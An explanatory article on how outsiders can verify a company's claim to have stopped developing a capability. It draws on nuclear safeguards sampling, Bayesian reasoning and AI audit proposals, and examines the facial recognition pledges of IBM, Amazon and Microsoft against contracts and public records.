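# Verifying that a company has stopped developing a capability it renounced

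## What a company claims when it says it has stopped

In November 2021 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would shut down Facebook's face recognition system and delete the templates, or stored face measurements, of more than a billion people. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Meta's vice-president for artificial intelligence, Pesenti (2021), added that the company would "continue working on these technologies" for narrower purposes, such as helping people back into a locked account.

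A discontinuation claim is a company's statement that it has stopped selling, using, developing or researching something, or has deleted it. Verification means finding out whether the claim is true, and a verifier is anyone outside the company who does this, such as a privacy regulator who searches its servers or a journalist who reads its government contracts.

Much of the thinking about verification comes from arms control, where states make the promises. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for governments to check one another's AI projects and notes that the same approaches could be used to regulate companies domestically. The vocabulary carries over well, although the two settings differ, most obviously because a court can order a company to open its files.

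### Why a stop is harder to show than an achievement

A company that says it has stopped developing a capability is making a claim about all its offices, servers, contractors and subsidiaries on every day since the announcement. No single observation can verify all of that, whereas a company that says it has built something can prove it by showing the result. One hidden project is enough to refute the claim that work has stopped, but investigators who find nothing may have looked in the wrong place.

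The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, has sent inspectors into the field since 1962. Yet the IAEA (2022) says in its safeguards glossary that it cannot give absolute assurance and aims for "credible assurances" instead. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what AI policy can learn from arms control, Daley (2026) writes, "We will not prove the negative," and proposes trying to detect serious cheating early enough to respond.

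The problem gets worse with time, because a company can resume development at any point after the verifier leaves, whereas a demonstration stays true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI developers, warns that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks because developers change their systems constantly.

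The claim also has a scope, which is the technology, activities, customers and subsidiaries it covers and the date from which it applies. Small differences in scope can decide whether anyone can check the claim at all. For example, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists as checkable a rule that governs 90% of the data used to train a large model, but does not extend this to a rule that governs 100%, because a developer could break the stricter rule with a small amount of computing that the checks would miss.

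### What there is to stop

A company can stop training AI models, such as those behind face recognition systems and chatbots, and still keep the ones it has already trained. A model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. During training, computers repeatedly run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. A training run is this whole process from start to finish, and it produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy of that file and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

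The arithmetic happens on specialised chips, which are often compared against the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and use "compute" as shorthand for computing power. The most capable models need enormous amounts of compute, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that the requirement has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

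A company can therefore stop any one of several things without stopping the others. Meta withdrew a product and promised to delete data, but continued development. The blog post *Facebook, But Not Meta, Ends Face Recognition* (2021) quotes the AI scholar Kate Crawford, who pointed out that the company was also keeping DeepFace, its face recognition model.

| What the company gives up | One sign an outsider could look for |
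|---|---|
| Selling to some customers | No new contracts or payments in those customers' purchasing records |
| Offering a product | The feature no longer works when someone tries it |
| Using it internally | No entries in the company's own usage logs |
| Developing it | No large training runs for it on the company's chips |
| Researching it | No new papers, patents or job advertisements on the subject |
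| Keeping the data, code, weights and staff | Specialists move to other employers; deleted files leave no outward sign |

Items lower on the list leave fewer signs. The buyer also keeps records of a sale, and anyone with an account can test a public product. Internal use leaves signs only in places the company controls. Development is a partial exception, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and the buildings and electricity to run them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board regards computing power as one of the most promising things to verify because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, whereas people can easily copy data and algorithms.

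Research needs far less computing capacity. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of those advances took less computation than eight H100 chips can perform in a few days, or about 10²¹ FLOP. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". Researchers also need larger experiments, which are easier to detect, because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one. But a company could continue a good deal of research without running them.

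Retention leaves the least evidence. A copy of a model's weights can be stored on a drive that draws no power, and deleting one copy doesn't show a verifier whether others remain. This is a problem because what a company keeps largely determines how quickly it could resume development.

### Correct, complete, and compared with what

Suppose a company declares that it held three collections of face photographs and has deleted all three. A verifier has to check both the correctness and the completeness of that declaration. It is correct if what it says is true, which here means the three collections are gone, and complete if the company left out nothing it should have declared, such as a fourth collection.

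The distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one comes from nuclear inspections. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* calls a state's declaration correct if the state has diverted none of the material it declared, and complete if no undeclared material or activities exist. For a long time inspectors concentrated on correctness, starting, according to an IAEA account, with each state's initial report. In the early 1990s, the agency learned of undeclared nuclear material at undeclared sites in countries it was already inspecting. It responded with a reform programme and, in 1997, a new model agreement that gave inspectors wider rights to information and access.

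The same IAEA account concludes that no agency can effectively verify that a state's declaration is complete unless the state cooperates closely. The same is probably true of companies. An outsider can check whether the items on a company's list are accurate, but usually needs help from someone inside to establish that the list leaves nothing out.

The baseline declaration is a full list of what existed before the stop, and a verifier makes all later checks against it. For a face recognition company, it might name every photo collection, trained model and backup, and every customer who received a copy. Without it, a verifier who is told that three datasets were deleted can't tell how many remain. Drawing one up for a large AI developer would be laborious. Brundage and colleagues describe what such a company typically has: saved versions from different points in training, research models used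 only internally, variants for particular customers, and in some cases weights stored in a customer's own data centre. They warn that an auditor can correctly find the flagship product to be in order and miss a riskier system elsewhere. A company that meant to cheat would also leave the important item off the baseline, so a verifier needs to check that the baseline is complete before relying on it.

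Restart time is how long the company would need to regain the capability from what it has kept. A firm that switched off a face-matching service but saved the weights could have it running again the same day. If it deleted the weights and kept the photographs and code, it would have to pay for another training run. If it had also lost the engineers, it would have to hire replacements first. Nuclear inspectors use a similar measure, conversion time. The IAEA estimates that a state with its facilities ready would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium metal into weapon components, but three to twelve months if it started from low-enriched uranium. The agency uses these estimates to decide how quickly it must detect a diversion.

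### The conflict between openness and secrecy

A company with nothing to hide often has good reasons to refuse access, even though access would settle so much. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) modeled the underlying problem for states, where one state may arm in secret while another watches.

In each period, a secret effort succeeds with probability λ, and success reveals it. If the effort has not yet succeeded, monitoring detects it with probability τ, so the total chance of exposure is λ + τ(1 − λ). With λ at 0.1, raising τ from 0.2 to 0.8 raises that chance from 28% to 82%. An agreement holds only if the chance of exposure multiplied by what the cheater would lose exceeds the expected gain from cheating. More access helps the agreement by raising τ, but it also shows the watching state where the other is weak. If it reveals too much, the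 watching state may gain more by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it has learned. In some cases no agreement is possible, because no level of access is both revealing enough to reassure one side and safe enough for the other.

For companies, the dangers of inspection are more commercial and legal than military. To confirm that a laboratory is not training a forbidden model, an inspector has to look at what it is training, which may be its most valuable trade secret. Confirming that a firm has erased certain people's photographs can require searching a database full of other people's, which privacy law may forbid. Inspection also weakens security, because each additional person with access to a model's weights gives thieves another way to obtain them. Brundage and colleagues count at least two leading AI companies that have already had research secrets stolen. They add that rivals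 who share an auditor may worry about the auditor passing information between them.

The seriousness of this problem depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies technologies with both civilian and military uses, and Daley draws on it to contrast missile silos with fermenters. A silo is large and fixed and has few other uses, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of processes unrelated to weapons but valuable to a competitor. AI falls somewhere between the two, because a large cluster of chips is easy to find but may run permitted research, commercial products and the banned project.

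A refusal of access is therefore hard to interpret. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, and Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein's regime, not because it had weapons to hide. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access "without adequate justification". That condition matters a great deal because an AI developer can nearly always point to some real secret. A refusal is a reason to have less confidence in the company's claim, but on its own it is weak evidence that the company broke its word.

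Companies already let outsiders see confidential information under controlled conditions. Firms considering a merger use "clean teams", people who may see the other side's confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would give them an unfair advantage. Brundage and colleagues propose similar arrangements for AI auditors, including work on the company's premises and on monitored devices. Daley wants inspected parties to be able to check exactly what a monitoring system collected and passed on, but doubts whether anyone can yet guarantee this against a hostile state. Daley also expects a spiral in which fear of leaks leads the inspected side to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubt, and the doubt leads to demands for still more access.

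### Who wants the proof

Deciding how much proof is enough takes judgement as well as measurement. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. As Daley recounts, no scientist had derived either number. Each reflected how much remaining uncertainty a government would accept. The treaty of that year left out underground tests, which would have required the inspections.

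The people who want proof from a company also differ in how much they need, because they stand to lose different things. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of audit that help show how much these needs differ.

A customer usually wants to know only whether the service they pay for still does what the company renounced. An audit at the lowest level might answer that in a few weeks to a few months, for perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, but it relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. An audit at the second level adds internal documents and staff interviews, takes months, and might cost a million dollars or more. Neither would reveal an undisclosed training run, so both are better at testing whether the company's statements are correct than whether they are complete.

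A regulator must consider completeness and be able to defend its finding if the company contests it. The third level seems closer to what it needs. At that level, auditors stay for years, can examine any system, and reconcile the company's computing records well enough to notice a major hidden run.

Rivals have the most demanding standard. A company that stops because its competitor has promised to stop could permanently lose its position if the promise is false, so it has to find out quickly. It would want something like the proposal's fourth level, called "treaty-grade", which is designed to catch deliberate deception. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible with existing methods. Better methods would not remove every objection. When four American AI companies endorsed a potential pause in September 2026, *Why a swift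 AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reported that sceptics distrusted both the companies and the proposed evaluators, citing financial and personal ties between them. Some critics also suspected that a slowdown would mainly protect the leading companies' advantage.

The public has a stake in whether the company has stopped but almost no means of checking, so it depends on a published summary of someone else's work. Financial auditors have long struggled with what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap", in which people believe that a clean audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less. Discontinuation claims are open to the same misunderstanding, because when a verifier reports finding no trace of a renounced project, many readers will conclude that the project doesn't exist.

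## What it shows to search and find nothing

Whether readers should draw that conclusion depends on how good the search was. The detection probability, D, is the chance that a check would find a violation if there were one. Two people can truthfully report that they found nothing even though their checks had very different values of D. A journalist who looks for a renounced project in the company's press releases has a D close to zero, because a cheating company would be unlikely to announce it. An auditor who spends months in the company's computing records might have a D of 70%.

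### How far a clean result should lower suspicion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, turns D into an amount of reassurance. Let p be the probability, as someone judged it before the check, that the company is breaking its word. If the check never accuses an honest company, then

P(violation | nothing found) = p(1 − D) / [p(1 − D) + (1 − p)]

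The numerator is the chance that the company is cheating and the check missed it. The denominator adds the chance that the company is honest, which gives the total chance of finding nothing.

Suppose 20 of 100 companies that have renounced a capability are cheating, so p is 20%. A check with a D of 20% catches four of the cheats and clears the other 16, along with the 80 honest companies. About 17% of the 96 cleared companies are then cheating, only slightly below the original 20%. A check with a D of 70% catches 14 cheats and misses six, so about 7% of the 86 companies it clears are cheating. If a second, independent check also has a D of 70%, it catches most of those six, and about 2% of the companies that pass both checks are cheating.

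| Suspicion before the check | After a check with D = 20% | After a check with D = 70% | After two independent checks with D = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 17% | 7% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 23% | 8% |

The rule doesn't provide a way to choose p. A customer who has never had trouble with the company might start at 5%, and a rival who has seen it break a promise might start at 50%. They can both use the same D, but they will still disagree after the same clean audit.

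### When two checks miss the same thing

The 2% figure holds only if the two checks are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. Often they aren't independent. For example, two auditors who both work from the company's own list of data centres will both overlook any data centre that isn't on it.

Suppose one violation in five is of a kind neither auditor can see, and each auditor catches 87.5% of the rest. Each still has a D of 70%, because 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. Together they catch only 79% of violations, whereas independent auditors would catch 91%. If the initial probability of a violation is 20%, two clean reports lower it to about 5%. Hiring more auditors with the same blind spot hardly helps, since even an unlimited number could not bring it below 4.8%.

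For nuclear inspections, the IAEA glossary distinguishes random error, which shrinks when an inspector repeats a measurement, from systematic error, which does not. Repeating a check on a company likewise helps only if chance affected the earlier result. If a secret training run leaves traces for 30 days, an inspector who visits on one randomly chosen day in a 90-day quarter has a one-in-three chance of arriving while they exist. More visits on random days raise that chance, but they don't help an inspector who wouldn't recognise the traces.

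It is better to combine checks that fail for different reasons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six "largely independent" layers: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. If a company tampers with a power sensor, its engineers can still report the violation. But some of the layers could fail together. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, so a small, loyal team could defeat both.

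### How many items to inspect

When an inspector checks a random sample, part of D comes straight from arithmetic. Suppose a company lists N server racks, the cabinets that hold its computers, and declares that none of them is working on the renounced project. For d of the racks, the declaration is false. The inspector opens n racks chosen at random. Any one falsified rack escapes with probability 1 − n/N, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the chance of missing them all that the inspector is prepared to accept, and solving for n gives

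n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

The IAEA uses this formula to plan its measurements of nuclear material. With 1,000 racks, 50 of them falsified, and β at 5%, it gives 58.2, so the inspector has to open about 58 racks, or 59 under the agency's practice of always rounding up. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that in nuclear safeguards an exact calculation never requires more samples than the formula and requires at most three fewer. For the racks, the exact answer is 57.

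It may seem surprising that opening fewer than 6% of the racks gives a 95% chance of detection. The reason is that the inspector needs to hit only one of the 50. The required sample grows quickly as the violation gets smaller:

| Falsified racks among 1,000 | Racks to open for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 59 |
| 10 | 259 |
| 5 | 451 |
| 1 | 950 |

The size of the site matters much less. With 10,000 racks and 500 of them falsified, the inspector would need to open 60.

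An inspector has to decide in advance how small a violation is worth catching. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist 2017), a training text from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of a power station with 100 fuel assemblies that each hold 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235. For low-enriched uranium, the IAEA sets the threshold at 75 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly enough for one bomb after further processing. A state would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies to divert that much, and measuring five assemblies gives about a 50% chance of catching it. The IAEA accepts 50% for this material but wants 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which are much closer to use in a weapon. For an AI company, the equivalent of the 15 assemblies would be the number of racks that the smallest forbidden training run needs.

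An inspector who opens a falsified rack also has to recognise what it is doing, and the IAEA counts both steps in the detection probability, D. If the inspector recognises a falsified rack only half the time, opening 59 racks gives a D of about 78% instead of 95%.

Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, applies similar reasoning to nuclear warheads that might be hidden among the 7,852 working satellites of the Starlink network. Spacecraft that inspected a random tenth of the satellites would have a 37% chance of finding at least one of five warheads. If they found none, someone who had thought there was a 20% chance that the warheads were there would lower that estimate to about 14%. To have a 90% chance of finding a single warhead, the inspectors would have to visit every satellite, which in one of Huber's designs takes 69 inspecting spacecraft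 instead of 17.

### What sampling from a list cannot find

These figures apply only to racks on the list, because an inspector can't select a rack that the company left off. An inspector could open all 1,000 declared racks and learn nothing about an undeclared building across town, so D is zero for a project in that building.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that a set of checks is about as good as its weakest part, because a rational violator will choose the route least likely to be detected. Suppose the sampling plan has a D of 95% but the verifier has only a 20% chance of finding an undeclared site. If the company knows both figures, the whole effort has a D of about 20%, and a clean result lowers a 20% suspicion only to 17%. This holds if both routes cost the company about the same, but building a secret data centre costs far more than mislabelling work in an existing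 one, so the true D may be somewhat higher.

Besides checking the objects and sites that a company or state has declared, verifiers need to search for any it left out. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes doing both in parallel as normal practice. At the power station in Geist's example, inspectors measure five fuel assemblies but count all of them. For data centres, Scher and Thiergart suggest counting the chips and comparing the building's power use with what the declared chips should draw. Both methods could expose extra racks in a building the inspector already knows about, but finding an unknown building requires other evidence.

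### False alarms

Checks sometimes flag an honest company, because meters drift and engineers mislabel jobs. The formula for a clean result assumed this never happens. Statisticians write α for the probability that a check raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. The IAEA generally keeps α to around 1% for its statistical tests, because each alarm has to be investigated.

Small false alarm rates add up over many checks. If each check of an honest company has an independent probability α of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in k checks is 1 − (1 − α)^k. An inspector who opens 59 racks, with a 1% false alarm rate for each, has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm at an honest company. An inspector who treated any alarm as proof would accuse about 19 of the 20 cheats among the 100 companies above, but also 36 of the 80 honest companies, so only about a third of the accused would be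 guilty.

A verifier can reduce false alarms by requiring a bigger discrepancy before reacting, but it will then miss more violations. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* describes this approach at the IAEA, where inspectors compare each item's reported and measured values and investigate if the difference exceeds a threshold. Suppose a verifier compares a company's declared electricity use with a meter every month, the measurement errors follow a bell curve, and a hidden project would add three standard deviations to the reading. If the verifier investigates whenever the meter reads more than two standard deviations above the declared amount, it would raise a false alarm in about 2.3% of months when there is no hidden project and miss a hidden project in about 16% of months when there is one. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations would cut the false alarm rate to about 0.1%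 but increase the miss rate to 50%.

| False alarm rate per check | Chance of at least one false alarm in 12 monthly checks | Chance that a single check catches the project |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 91% |
| 1% | 11% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 46% |

Changing the threshold can't improve both columns at once; that takes more precise measurements or more data. A cheat can also evade item-by-item thresholds by falsifying many items slightly and staying below the limit on each. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* therefore examines a second test that pools the differences across all the inspected items, which is better at detecting many small falsifications.

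The IAEA chooses its false alarm rate before it runs the test. A company under investigation should want its verifier to do the same, because a verifier that sets the threshold after seeing the data can get whichever result it prefers.

The choice is easier if an alarm leads to a second look rather than straight to an accusation. Suppose a careful follow-up wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms and correctly confirms 90% of real ones. Probably none of the 36 honest companies would then be accused, but about 17 of the 19 cheats would be. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a similar sequence, in which the verifier first asks for clarification, then investigates the suspicious site or team, then requests more intrusive access. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the company switch off some of its chips during the investigation, or the enforcing parties could impose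 a partial penalty to deter companies from building up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones. An honest company can also bear the cost of a shutdown, so the verifier needs much stronger grounds for demanding one than for asking a question.

### How to report that a search found nothing

"We found no evidence of a violation" is compatible with any value of D. To make the finding useful, the verifier has to publish what it searched, what the company refused to show, and how large a violation it would probably have detected.

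The IAEA varies its wording according to how much it was able to check. In its conclusions for 2024, it stated for 75 states that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". Another 61 states had also accepted the wider inspection rights, but the agency vouched only for their declared material because it had not finished evaluating whether they had undeclared material. A reader who knows the convention can tell from the word "all" that the agency is vouching for completeness as well as correctness.

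The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran after military attacks had interrupted inspections, shows how to describe a search that mostly could not take place. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in early June and had no access to any other declared site during the reporting period. The agency wrote that it therefore could not say how much enriched uranium Iran now had, where it was, or whether enrichment had stopped. It gave its last estimate, 9,874.9 kilograms as of 13 June 2025, and explained the basis for it. It did not present the lack of access as proof of innocence or guilt.

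A report on the company with 1,000 racks could be just as specific. It might state that inspectors opened 59 racks, chosen at random from the company's list, between March and June, and that the company refused to show them its job logs from before March. The inspectors had about a 95% chance of detecting a project that occupied 50 or more of the listed racks during their visits, assuming they would have recognised it. They had little chance of detecting one that used five racks, and none of detecting one on unlisted machines. The report should also say whether the company had agreed beforehand to hand over the logs, because a broken promise of access is more suspicious than a limit both sides accepted at the start. When the IAEA has a right of access, it treats a refusal as a possible anomaly in itself.

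Some of this information would help a cheating company, which would learn that it could probably misuse five racks without being caught. The verifier can limit this risk by keeping its future inspection dates and its choice of racks secret. But if it also withholds the size of violation it could detect, outsiders can't interpret the result.

For many checks, such as whether an interview will expose a lie, D cannot be calculated from a formula. Verifiers can estimate it by having a separate team plant a mock violation and seeing whether the inspectors find it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for adversarial testing of proposed checks before governments rely on them. When the estimate is rough, a range conveys the uncertainty better than a single number. If D is between 30% and 70%, a clean result lowers a 20% suspicion to between 15% and 7%.

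## What contracts and public records revealed about facial recognition pledges

In June 2020, during protests across the United States over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each promised to limit their facial recognition business. Journalists later compared some of these promises with public documents, such as government contract notices. This kind of check is inexpensive and doesn't need the company's cooperation, so it is often the first one an outsider can make.

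### How to check a pledge against public records

The checker first needs the exact words of the pledge, because headlines tend to simplify them. For example, Meyer (2020) was headlined *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, but the article reported that IBM had said only that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition software.

The next step is to list what would contradict each phrase. A new contract with a police force would contradict a promise not to sell to the police, but might not contradict a promise not to sell them one product. It is best to make this list before searching, just as an inspector should set an alarm threshold in advance. Afterwards, it is tempting to read the promise broadly enough to cover whatever turned up, or so narrowly that nothing counts.

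Only then does the checker search the records. Each type has its own weaknesses:

| Record | What it might reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Government procurement notices | A sale, with its date, value and supplier | Some appear years late, and many name only the main contractor |
| Government inventories of AI systems | An agency's use of a product | The agency writes the description and may keep it vague |
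| Freedom-of-information releases | Contract terms, emails and internal reports | Officials can black out the important parts |
| Patents | Inventions the company wanted to protect | Applications usually stay secret for 18 months, so a new one may describe old work |
| Job advertisements | The skills the company is hiring for | A "computer vision" engineer might work on something else |
| Archived web pages | The original pledge and later changes to it | The archive may have missed a version |

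Freedom-of-information replies can reveal little. The civil liberties group Statewatch asked the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, about police data contracts with BAE Systems. Statewatch's *UK hands millions to BAE Systems for police data plans* reports that the reply offered "little concrete information" on the aims of one contract worth £2.3 million.

When a search turns something up, the checker has to decide whether it breaks the pledge. Activity that every reasonable reading of the pledge forbids is a breach, and activity that the pledge clearly doesn't cover is an exception. If one reasonable reading forbids the activity and another allows it, the finding is ambiguous.

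### IBM and the Home Office contract

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, made the company's pledge in a letter to members of Congress on 8 June 2020. Three years later, Bicheno (2023) noted in *UK signs contract with IBM to provide police with facial recognition tech* that the letter seemed to survive only on the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, but the blog post *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* had reproduced the full text.

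"IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software," Krishna wrote. He added that IBM opposed and would "not condone" the use of any technology, including other vendors' facial recognition, for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights.

Other statements that week changed the pledge's scope. IBM told The Verge that it would also stop developing and researching the technology (Peters, 2020, *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology*). ASIS's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* cited an Axios report that IBM would keep supporting existing customers. The letter didn't mention this exception.

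IBM did not define "general purpose," the most important phrase in its pledge, though it could easily have been more precise. Its earlier policy paper, *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*, had divided the technology into three types. Face detection finds a face in a picture without identifying anyone. Authentication compares a face with one stored profile, as when someone unlocks a phone. Matching, also called one-to-many matching, compares a face with a whole database. IBM associated this type with police work.

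In September 2020 IBM wrote to the US Department of Commerce to recommend export controls on one-to-many facial recognition systems. It called them the type "most likely to be used" for mass surveillance, racial profiling and other abuses, as quoted in DT Next's *IBM calls for limiting export of facial recognition software*. IBM did not say that every such system violated human rights. Its earlier paper had opposed blanket bans and said that matching could help investigators find suspects or missing children.

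Two months after its pledge, IBM won a £7 million contract for an interface that would let British police search their databases, including with the Police National Database's matching algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*.

In 2022 the Home Office advertised a much larger contract to build and run a platform for matching fingerprints and faces. The tender notice on the government's procurement site, Find a Tender, already included a final stage called "Facial matching for law enforcement use-case", so anyone who read it could have known that the winner would be expected to support police face matching.

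IBM won the contract and signed it on 28 June 2023. Three weeks later, the Home Office (2023) published an award notice that set out five stages. The first two covered fingerprints. In the third, the platform would take over matching immigrants' fingerprints and faces, which would also prepare it for police face matching. The fourth stage would add passport and other collections, and the fifth would add police face matching. The notice valued the contract at £65.7 million, but the Home Office (2023) corrected this to £54.7 million within days because the first figure had included tax.

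Liberty Investigates, the journalism arm of a British civil liberties group, found the contract and reported on it with The Verge. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* compared the five stages with the 2020 letter and IBM's warning about one-to-many matching. IBM replied that the contract was consistent with its pledge because the company still did not offer general purpose facial recognition and the platform was not for mass surveillance. IBM said police and immigration officers would use the platform to identify suspects from stored fingerprints and photographs, and that it could not take in video, which a system would typically need to pick faces out of a crowd.

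IBM could also have argued, though it did not in its published reply, that its letter renounced general purpose "IBM" software. The matching software on this platform probably came from another supplier. The Home Office (2018) had divided the project into a platform and the algorithms that would run on it, and a Home Office (2021) notice records a separate £4.6 million contract for face-matching software with IDEMIA, a French biometrics company. If IBM supplied only the platform, it may have kept the first sentence of its pledge. A system built for one ministry is also hard to call general purpose.

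This argument doesn't help with the letter's second sentence, which covered other vendors' technology. Whether IBM broke that part depends on whether police face matching is itself an abuse. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International told Wilding that no one-to-many use of facial recognition is compatible with human rights law. If he is right, the contract was a breach. But IBM had never accepted that view, and in its September letter it made only the weaker claim that these systems were likely to be abused.

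The finding is therefore ambiguous. The contract contradicts the simpler promise in the headlines, that IBM was leaving facial recognition altogether, and people who relied on that version had good reason to feel misled. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* pointed out that IBM had never defined "general purpose" and that defining it now could look like changing its pledge after the fact.

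It is also unclear whether police ever searched for faces on IBM's platform. According to the Home Office's *Strategic Facial Matching API and associated Services* (2024), the ministry was building a national face-matching service for law enforcement, with a first version planned for that spring. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) confirmed that IDEMIA's software would do the matching. Neither document mentions IBM. The award notice shows the work IBM agreed to do, but not whether it delivered the final stage.

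The IDEMIA notice also shows why a search that finds no contracts can be misleading. The Home Office awarded the contract in February 2019, but the notice's publication date is December 2021. Someone who looked for the notice in 2020 would not have found it, and a search today may miss recent contracts for the same reason.

### Amazon and the FBI

Two days after IBM's letter, Amazon announced its own pledge in a two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Rekognition is Amazon's image and video analysis service, and the pledge covered "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology". Amazon said it would still let organisations like Thorn, which fights child sexual exploitation, use the service to rescue trafficking victims and find missing children. In 2021, Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely.

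In January 2024, FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported a new entry in the US Justice Department's public inventory of its AI systems. The FBI was in the "initiation" phase of Project Tyr, which would customise Rekognition to find items in lawfully acquired images and videos. The entry mentioned nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information", but not facial recognition.

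Amazon replied that it was false to suggest it had relaxed the moratorium, and that nothing in the entry indicated a violation by the FBI. Rekognition has many functions that don't compare faces, it said. But the moratorium it described was narrower than the one it had announced:

| | Announcement, June 2020 | Reply to FedScoop, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may not use it | "police" | "police departments" |
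| What they may not use | "facial recognition technology" | Rekognition's "face comparison feature" |
| For what purpose | Not limited | "criminal investigations" |

An Amazon spokeswoman had given Wilding much the same narrower wording in 2023, so Amazon did not invent it to defend Project Tyr. The differences in wording could still determine whether the moratorium covers the FBI, because most people would call FBI agents police, but "police department" usually means a city or county force. FedScoop could not establish how Amazon applied the moratorium to federal agencies.

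Project Tyr is another ambiguous case. Either wording of the pledge would allow the FBI to use Rekognition to detect weapons or nudity. If the FBI also used it to compare faces, that would break the 2020 pledge on an ordinary reading, but perhaps not the later one. Neither Amazon nor the Justice Department would clarify whether the FBI had access to the face functions. Amazon's statement that the entry didn't indicate a violation was accurate, but it doesn't rule out that the FBI could use face comparison.

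In 2019 the news site Nextgov reported that the FBI had been testing Rekognition's face matching on surveillance footage since 2018. The Justice Department did not tell FedScoop what became of that test or whether Project Tyr continued it. A document in the FBI's online library of released records appears to contradict some of the reporting, but much of the document is blacked out. No public document shows which Rekognition functions the FBI used, though Amazon's usage records presumably could.

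### Microsoft's exception for federal agencies

Microsoft promised in June 2020 not to sell facial recognition software to US police departments until a national law governed the technology. When Wilding asked about the promise three years later, a spokeswoman pointed to the company's website, which said Microsoft policy prohibited use of its Azure AI Face service "by or for state or local police in the US".

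The newer wording is stricter in one way, because the words "or for" prohibit a contractor from buying the service and running searches for a police force. Microsoft could say it had sold nothing to the police in that case, but the contractor would still be breaking the policy. The newer wording also makes the exceptions easier to see, since "state or local" leaves out the FBI and other federal agencies, and "in the US" leaves out police in other countries. A contract like IBM's with the Home Office would not have broken either version.

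Wilding reported no sale that contradicted Microsoft's pledge. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the investigation focused on IBM and the United States has thousands of state and local police forces, many of which do their own purchasing. A search of a few large cities' contracts would be unlikely to find a single sale somewhere in the country.

### How to write a pledge that outsiders can test

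The IBM case might have been easy to settle if the company had written its pledge differently. A testable version could read:

> From 8 June 2020, IBM and the companies it controls will not sell police, immigration or border agencies in any country a system that compares a face with stored images of more than one person, or build, host or maintain such a system for them. This applies whoever wrote the matching software. The only exceptions are the existing contracts listed in Annex A, which end on the dates given there. IBM will publish the customer, purpose and value of every new biometrics contract with such an agency within 30 days of signing it. IBM will announce any change to this pledge 90 days before it takes effect.

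This wording replaces "general purpose" with a description of one-to-many matching from IBM's own policy paper. "Build, host or maintain" covers a company that supplies the platform while another supplies the algorithm. Under this wording, IBM would have breached the pledge on the day it signed the Home Office contract, even though the platform could not process video.

The duty to publish contracts helps outsiders check whether IBM's list is complete. If a government notice names a contract missing from the list, the omission is itself a breach and a reason to suspect other gaps. The notice period for changes would make it harder for IBM to narrow the pledge quietly, though IBM could still withdraw it openly.

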